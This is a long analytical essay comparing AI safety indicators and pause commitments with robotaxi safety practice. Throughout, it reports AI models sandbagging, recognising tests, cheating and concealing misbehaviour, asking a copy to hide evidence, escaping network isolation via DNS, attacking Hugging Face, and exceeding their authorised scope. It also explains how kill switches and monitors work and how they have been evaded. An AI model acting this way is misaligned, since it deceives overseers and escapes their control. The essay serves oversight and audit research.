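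The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets a safety buffer as a multiple of the time horizon would get very different amounts of protection depending on the horizon it starts from.

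METR's new version, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks about a work week long, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

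At that pace, the time horizon would grow from 40 hours to 160, a working month, in a little over seven months. Adding tasks that long is expensive. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $24,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human labour in a separate study, and a reliable average requires attempts by several people.

The models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks that a computer can check therefore seems to be weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgement.

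### Models that recognise a test

A developer can tune a driving system to a test, but the system itself does not ordinarily recognise the test and act differently. Language models often can recognise a test, and this evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

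A model would not need to sandbag much to stay below a threshold. If the limit is 60% on a set of hacking tasks and the model can solve 70% of them, it needs to deliberately fail just over one in seven of the tasks it could solve. Those failures might look like ordinary mistakes.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind it was reading, with up to five differently worded questions. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

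These figures may overstate what a model notices on its own, because the researchers asked it directly. The test transcripts also contained more short questions and the real ones more coding sessions, so some may have been easy to tell apart. The figures could also be too low, because a model could hide its awareness from this test too, and Li and colleagues could not rule that out.

The simplest way to detect whether a model is aware of being tested is to count how often its written reasoning refers to being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such references rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite evidence that reasoning about tests emerged in OpenAI's o3 from capabilities training alone, so developers can't assume that only safety training causes it.

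Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet another AI model that read the outputs found no sign of awareness in at least 94% of them. The internal signal also poorly predicted which outputs showed awareness, with a correlation below 0.19, about what a random pattern would give. The six models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those, but a low count of mentions is weak evidence that a model is unaware.

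Awareness matters to a safety case only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. In another, only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%, meaning a difference in how often they complied with requests depending on whether they believed they were being observed. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signs of awareness changed safety-related behaviour. The effect probably varies a lot between models, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

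When a model behaves much better in tests than in real use, running more tests doesn't correct the estimate. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it does. It will overstep in only about 1% of tests, whether the developer runs 1,000 or a million. The zero-event bound fails for the same reason.

### When the reasoning stops being readable

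Developers learn about many of these problems, including cheating and test awareness, by reading a model's written reasoning. This is useful only while the text reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalised a model in training for writing about tests, the model might stop mentioning them but still recognise them and adjust its behaviour.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning.

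A falling indicator can be hard to interpret. For example, notes about hiding mistakes were much rarer in GPT-6 Astra's internal summaries than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra may be more honest, or it may write fewer such notes while doing the same things. To tell which, an investigator would need to compare the notes with what the models did, and to know whether any of the training had discouraged writing them. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

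### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One precaution is to use several indicators for each claim. METR's new judgement tasks show why, because they revealed a weakness that the time horizon did not. METR has also tried an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves a piece of software more cheaply than people do. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. This measure gives a graded result instead of a pass or fail, so it should stay useful for longer. But its human baseline is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

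Extra indicators help less when they share a weakness. A model that can detect when it is being tested could distort its results on ten benchmarks at once, much as heavy rain at night blinded both of the taxi's sensors.

Refreshing the tests has worked well against exhaustion, since METR needed longer tasks to measure beyond 16 hours. Hiding them has worked less well, since GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. Neither remedy does much about awareness, because a model can still recognize a new or secret test as a test.

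Tests built from real conversations are more promising, but they may not be entirely natural. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in such conversations with newly generated ones. The conversations still carried traces of the original model, which affected how test-like they seemed.

Measuring models in real use avoids artificial tests and can give quite different results. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks suggest that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports a METR study inside Anthropic that found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Both findings could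 be right, because one concerns task length and the other the pace of progress. The METR study also relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, so it still has some of the problems of testing.

Another drawback of real use is that the data arrive only after people have started using the model. A developer can begin with limited internal use, but it can measure dangerous abilities this way only by letting someone use them.

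The remaining remedy is to measure how reliable the test itself is. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, and Li and colleagues want developers to report evaluation awareness alongside safety results. Such measurements have already affected decisions. METR refused to treat its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust because of the cheating. Heidari and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because references to being tested appeared too often in the model's output.

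These measurements need checking too. In the EvalDetectBench study, the choice of questions changed a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models. The researchers could compare all 12 models only after choosing questions suited to each one.

UL 4600 offers a way to make this routine, although neither evaluator used it. A developer could write "this test measures what the model can do" as a claim in the safety case and attach a safety performance indicator (SPI) to it. For the time horizon, the SPI could be the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest under different rules for scoring cheating, with a limit of, say, two. For GPT-5.6 Sol the ratio was at least 23, so the developer would have had to remove the time horizon from its argument, even if the 11.3-hour estimate looked reassuring.

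## What must happen when a threshold is crossed

An indicator prevents harm only if someone acts in time when it crosses its threshold. OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that its models had reached the open internet, but it had no rule about what to do next, and in July its agents attacked Hugging Face. UL 4600 requires a company to respond when a safety performance indicator (SPI) violates its threshold, and Ratiu and colleagues have worked out what that response should include.

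### Restricting and repairing a fleet

Their scheme has four steps:

1. Engineers look for the root cause of the violation, because the right response to a dirty lens is different from the right response to badly trained software.
2. They update the safety case. They also add leading indicators if the existing ones gave too little warning, and lagging indicators if the violation revealed a new hazard.
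3. They restrict operation in proportion to the added risk. The company might lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. It might also service them more often.
4. They change the system itself, including its software and the data it learns from.

The order is flexible, and a restriction will often have to come before anyone knows the cause. In the hypothetical taxi fleet whose camera began to miss 3% of pedestrians in November, the company could keep its taxis off unlit streets at night while engineers find out whether dark coats are the cause. If they are, the engineers can retrain the software on more pictures of people in dark coats and then lift the restriction.

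How long the company can take to respond depends on the added risk and the size of the fleet. The expected number of extra collisions is the added risk per kilometre multiplied by the distance the fleet drives each day and the number of days before the response takes effect. Suppose the fault adds one collision per 10 million kilometres and each taxi drives 300 kilometres a day. A fleet of 100 taxis would have an extra collision about once a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one every three or four days. If the company accepts a 10% chance of an extra collision before the response takes effect, it has about a month for the small fleet and about eight hours for the large one.

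Nobody can retrain and test a detection system in eight hours, so the large fleet needs a restriction first. If staying off unlit streets removes 95% of the added risk, the time available grows from eight hours to nearly a week.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators for how well the company responds to violations. If the same SPI is violated again after the company has responded, the response was ineffective. If violations continue under a restriction, the company has to tighten it immediately, up to grounding the fleet. If new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones, the company has fallen behind and needs emergency measures. They call their scheme initial work and have not yet validated these indicators.

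The robotaxi company Cruise went through a similar sequence in 2023, mostly under pressure from a regulator. On 18 August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless operation nationwide.

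In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its recall filing, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The suspension came three weeks after the crash, partly because Cruise had left the dragging out of its crash report. Even after the repair, Cruise had not resumed its driverless service by the time its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024. Finding and fixing a fault may be enough to correct a safety case, but a regulator that no longer trusts the company can ask for more.

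### What OpenAI promised for a Critical model

AI developers can respond in similar ways, by strengthening a model's safeguards, limiting who may use it, pausing its training or withholding its release. OpenAI did all four between August and November 2026, so its promises can be compared with its decisions.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has Critical cyber capability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

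OpenAI's framework included an instruction to stop but no condition for restarting. OpenAI would write that condition itself. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### Astra from August to September

According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI read the threshold cautiously, acting before its tests had shown that Astra had the capability.

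OpenAI's response was milder than its framework's wording. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could reply that it had not confirmed the capability, and that the framework required a halt only until it had specified the new standards. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already working to make Astra generally available, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

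OpenAI disclosed further restrictions on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and a significant number of Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said teams would be unable to proceed until the requirements were met.

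OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites the company's chief scientist as saying that OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what that model could do.

The August announcement also set a much more specific rule than the framework's. If monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and the teams don't have to find the cause before pausing.

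OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, which Ratiu and colleagues would expect after any violation. The changes it announced that day added requirements, and it admitted its earlier monitoring had covered too little.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Fried (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that a broad release would come soon but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The release began on 3 September, only a month after the pause, as Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

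Limiting the strongest cyber abilities to selected users is like keeping a taxi out of a difficult district, because the riskiest part of the service stops while most of it continues. This is a reasonable response if the limits hold. But nobody could have predicted from the 2025 framework whether a Critical model would stay unreleased for years or reach customers in four weeks, because that depended on standards OpenAI wrote while preparing the release.

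### The 20 September escape and the 11-day halt

On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network isolation by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It used DNS queries to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors caught this within minutes.

The August rule required pausing only the affected activity. OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT Home, which cites the company's 18 November account. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The pause was the company's second of this kind in three months.

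By Ratiu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's response to the July attack was partly ineffective, because a model still got out after the company had strengthened the isolation of its research systems. The proper reaction was a tighter restriction, and OpenAI adopted one. It now says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the new environment.

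OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The framework's High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, and neither covers a tendency to exceed instructions. The framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with High capabilities, but it doesn't specify what level of disobedience should stop a release. OpenAI seems to have made this decision largely by judgement.

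The one written instruction to halt thus led to a partial pause, while OpenAI's firmest responses went beyond anything it had written down. This is to the company's credit, but it makes the next decision hard to predict. OpenAI chose an 11-day halt in September, but it could choose a shorter one when a competitor is about to release a rival model.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a faster way to stop its models. The company announced it on 9 November, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, and described it again on 18 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number from a central service. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the service whether the job may continue.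 To stop the job, a researcher or an automated monitor sets the service to refuse.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. If the central service fails, the system refuses every request. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case, so a reviewer who withdraws approval can enforce that decision directly.

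A hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls, can usually stop mid-sentence without endangering anyone. Robotaxis are harder to shut down safely. A car that switches off at a junction is a new hazard, so a company that grounds its fleet has to bring each car to a safe stop. OpenAI could already take down the models it serves to customers, because they run on more centralised systems than its research does.

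The 35 seconds that OpenAI's kill switch takes begin only when someone decides to stop the job, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and its teams then have 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the job runs for about an hour, and the switch accounts for about 1% of that. An hour would have been enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from their first escape to Hugging Face, but faster agents would leave less time. An automated monitor can save the half hour of human review by stopping the job itself, but false alarms would then interrupt more jobs. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many stops were mistaken.

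At a given violation rate, a larger fleet of agents commits more violations before the developer responds. Suppose a developer's agents do a million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in one of every 100,000, or ten times a day. If the developer stops the agents within an hour of a warning, it can expect less than half a violation. If the agents keep running for a week while managers debate, it can expect 70.

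Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. If it has stolen a password or left a program on another company's server, Control Room can cut off the agent but can't undo the theft or remove the program. Control Room works only on requests that pass through it, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

### When the model cannot be taken back

A developer loses central control of a model if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A car company can recall a vehicle it has sold because it can trace the owner and send an update, and most owners want the repair. Someone who downloaded a model to attack a hospital's network would not want to install a fix. The developer therefore has to choose its response to a crossed threshold before releasing the weights, and needs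 a larger safety margin because it can't correct a mistake afterwards. Theft of the weights has the same effect, which is why OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development at the High level.

AI models can also pose risks before release. Grounding a robotaxi fleet ends the danger its faulty software poses to pedestrians. But OpenAI's models escaped in July and September while the company was testing and training them, so withholding them from customers would not have prevented the escapes. Some restrictions therefore have to apply to the developer's own research, which means the people who decide whether to impose them would be slowing their own work.

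Root-cause analysis also has a different role in frontier AI than in automated driving. Once engineers have fixed a camera that missed pedestrians in dark coats, the violation is over. A model crosses a capability threshold because training made it better at the task, so there is no fault to fix. The developer may be unable to remove the ability without losing something customers pay for, since a model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. If the ability stays, the safeguards have to work for as long as anyone uses the model.

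The September escape was closer to a fault in a vehicle. OpenAI could correct the DNS misconfiguration and check that the same route was closed. It still had to find out why the model looked for a way out, because a model with that tendency may find another route. So an AI developer needs to follow the procedure from automated driving when its safeguards fail, and to impose lasting restrictions when a capability crosses a threshold.

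### Anthropic's pause commitment and the problem of rivals

When Cruise took its cars off the road, Waymo's cars did not become more dangerous. An AI developer that pauses can be less sure that pausing reduces overall risk, because a competitor may build a model with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic changed its best-known commitment because of this argument.

In the 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and periodic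 Risk Reports.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, and that a company acting alone could hardly meet the strictest security requirements in its earlier policy. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

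Whether one developer's pause reduces risk depends on how its rivals react. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds three. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from about four points to three. The pause increases the total risk only if the careless developer's risk then rises by more than a third, for example because it gains the other's customers and grows faster. That could happen, but a developer that gives this as a reason not to pause should have to estimate the effect, because otherwise any company could give the same reason, including the careless one.

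OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders could then see when OpenAI used the exception, but they would have to trust much of its reasoning.

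Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time. In UL 4600's terms, Amodei has made a claim on which the whole company depends without attaching an indicator to it.

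### Proposals for binding responses

A rule that covers all companies is the natural remedy if each one won't pause because of its rivals. Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines legislation based on five principles. The law would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely, and govern the pace of frontier development. The last two principles come closest to a binding response because they would constrain what a company does, while the others mainly produce information.

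Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. That liability would give developers a reason to respond to warning signs that no statute mentions.

thezvi agrees about both, but doubts that the requirements for reports and testing would have much force. The leading developers already test their models, and a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. Someone would need the authority to reject a report and impose a consequence.

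OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for legislation requiring developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure their systems. It promised separate proposals on pacing, and at the end of November the company backed shared capability thresholds. None of these proposals yet matches the California DMV's power to suspend Cruise's permits until the agency was satisfied.

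Existing law is weaker partly because it covers only some of a developer's promises. A developer can write one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keep another for its own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and may go beyond them. thezvi notes that Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A promise to halt development may be unenforceable if it appears only in the voluntary document. Even if the promise is enforceable, SB 53's maximum fine is less than one day's revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year.

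## Independent audit of which indicators are chosen

Companies in both automated driving and frontier AI mostly choose what they measure, so outsiders need a way to check those choices. A selection audit examines whether a company measures the right things. It differs from an accuracy audit, which checks whether a reported number is correct, and from a compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its own policy.

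In the invented taxi fleet, an accuracy auditor would watch a sample of recordings, count the pedestrians the camera missed and compare the result with the reported 1%. A compliance auditor would check whether the company reviewed its safety case when the figure rose to 3%. Neither would necessarily notice that the camera and the lidar fail together in heavy rain, because the company never counted the pedestrians both sensors missed. A selection auditor would ask why the engineers believed the misses were unrelated and what measurement would show they were wrong.

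Companies in both fields set their own thresholds. A company that measures little and promises little can therefore easily pass accuracy and compliance audits, and auditors would find fault with it only in a selection audit.

### Assessment under UL 4600

Under chapter 17 of UL 4600, the company audits its own safety case, and an independent assessor then judges whether the argument is sound and addresses everything the standard requires. The assessor can use the standard's lists of prompts to find hazards and measurements that the engineers left out. Chapter 16 makes safety performance indicators (SPIs) part of the safety case, so the assessor also has to judge the choice of SPIs. In effect, UL 4600 calls for a selection audit, although it doesn't use the term.

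UL 4600 lets an independent employee act as the assessor, but ISO 26262 defines independence more concretely. At its strictest level, the assessor must be independent in management, resources and release authority from the department that did the work. A manager who wants the vehicle on the road therefore can't cut the assessor's budget or overrule the findings.

This protects the assessor from the project team but not from the company, whose income may depend on the launch. Since the safety case can stay private, the public also has to trust that the assessor was thorough.

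### How to judge a set of indicators

Ratiu and colleagues don't discuss independent assessment, but their analysis of SPIs gives an assessor criteria to work with. They consider a set of indicators sufficient if it meets three conditions:

- Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle.
- Leading indicators predict losses early enough for the company to react.
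- Indicators cover all the important parts of the safety case.

To check the last condition, an auditor would learn more by asking how much harm could follow if each claim without an indicator were false, and how long it would take anyone to notice, than by counting indicators. If a safety case has 400 claims and 60 of them have an SPI, coverage is 15%. That could be adequate, or dangerous if one of the other 340 claims is that the sensors fail independently. Anthropic's assumption that its weapons classifiers ran on all traffic would have been a concern on both questions, since it was false for eleven months before the company closed the gap.

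Ratiu and colleagues also raise eleven objections to their own scheme, which they call challenge claims. The broadest is that roads are too complex and changeable for any set of SPIs to be sufficient. Another is that an SPI may miss too many failures of its claim. They also doubt that anyone can guarantee in advance that a leading indicator will predict losses, or that engineers can cover every branch of a large safety case. Most of the others concern what happens after a violation, such as the warning coming too late or engineers not finding the cause.

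Because nobody can rule out these objections before launch, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, which monitor the other indicators for signs that an objection is proving correct. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scheme, lists what must go wrong before each meta-SPI can register anything.

| What the meta-SPI detects | What it suggests | What has to go wrong first |
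|---|---|---|
| A loss with no SPI violation lower in the safety case | The indicators gave no warning | A loss |
| A failure of a high-level claim with no violation below it | The lower-level indicators predict poorly | A high-level failure |
| A new violation of an SPI before engineers have analysed the last one | The company has fallen behind | Repeated violations |
| A violation with no conclusive cause | The company needs better diagnostic tools | One violation |
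| Continuing violations that other data do not explain | The company may be missing a change in the system or a weakness in its indicators | Repeated violations |
| A repeat violation after the company has responded | The response was ineffective | Repeated violations |
| High-level failures that are still a surprise after the company has updated its indicators | The new indicators predict no better | Repeated high-level failures |
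| Continuing violations while a restriction is in force | The restriction is too loose | Repeated violations |

The meta-SPIs that most directly test the choice of indicators require a loss or a high-level failure. A high-level failure can be a near miss, such as a taxi that brakes too late for a pedestrian who jumps clear, so these meta-SPIs don't always require an injury. The other five can work on a fleet that has never come close to hurting anyone, but they mostly test how well the company handles violations. They also depend on the company's existing indicators. A company with very few SPIs would have very few violations, so most of these five would never register anything.

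Before launch, and for harms such as engineered pandemics, an auditor checking the choice of indicators must mainly read the argument and look for claims that nobody monitors.

Ratiu and colleagues have not validated the scheme. They chose not to challenge the claim that the company collects SPI data reliably, because they considered it less uncertain than the other claims. An auditor of frontier AI should probably challenge that claim first, because when a software flag switched off Anthropic's classifiers, it also switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem.

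### What Cruise left out of its account

A company can also have good data and give outsiders an incomplete account of it. Cruise had recordings of the crash on 2 October 2023 in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to rely on the video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections may have prevented officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not mention the dragging.

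California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that the report was false, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise correctly counted one collision between its car and a pedestrian, so an audit of the count's accuracy would have found no error. But the written report concealed a separate hazard, a car that moves with someone trapped underneath. An auditor reviewing the choice of indicators who watched a sample of crash recordings might have asked what Cruise measured about the seconds after a collision. One possible indicator is how far the car travels after it hits a person.

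The auditor would have needed the recordings to ask this, because the crash report left out the worst part of the event. Private conversations with staff would also have helped, because many of them knew about it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) published the clearest selection audit in frontier AI so far. It reviews the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that models could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6.

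The only inaccuracy METR found was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Its other criticisms concerned the choice of evidence. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that models could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. It recommended a better survey and other sources of evidence that would be "more leading indicators of AI progress".

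METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A company can thus be right about the risk while measuring the wrong things, which becomes dangerous when it applies the same measurements to a much stronger model.

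The review seems to have had some effect. METR prepared a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In November, METR published two more assessments of automated R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was more confident that they had not. Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's policy is a task for a compliance audit.

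For the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers had access to extensive non-public data. They had to choose which measurements could show how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so they did much of the work of an auditor who checks which indicators are chosen. Readers can check only part of this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

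### Six METR researchers inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

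Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms let the researchers do all three audits: compare published figures with internal data, check decisions against the policy, and look for dangers that Anthropic doesn't measure.

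The new terms clearly improve on earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that their METR review, published five days after the announcement, still followed an older agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a report can't discover what its writers overlooked in the company's systems. Anthropic's February report did not cover the contractor platforms where the classifiers were off, so a reader had little chance of finding the gap.

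SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has more limited terms. Reuters reports that it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, after a pilot review of the previous one, and that it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. SecureBio can audit the selection of indicators in that chapter by asking, for instance, whether Anthropic tests the right steps of making a weapon. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

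Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to help with model evaluations and adversarial testing, which mainly check particular results.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach. OpenAI had already allowed a narrower test. METR's *Updates* lists a project, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March, also with new findings. This work is closest to an accuracy audit of a safeguard. If a monitor catches 99%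 of the attacks its developer thought of, but outsiders find new ways around it within three weeks, that figure is a poor estimate of how well the monitor would do against a determined opponent.

### What laws and pledges require

The annual audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require from 2028 concern a framework that the developer writes itself, so auditors will be best placed to check whether the company did what it promised. They may find little wrong with a company that promised to measure only two dangers and did so.

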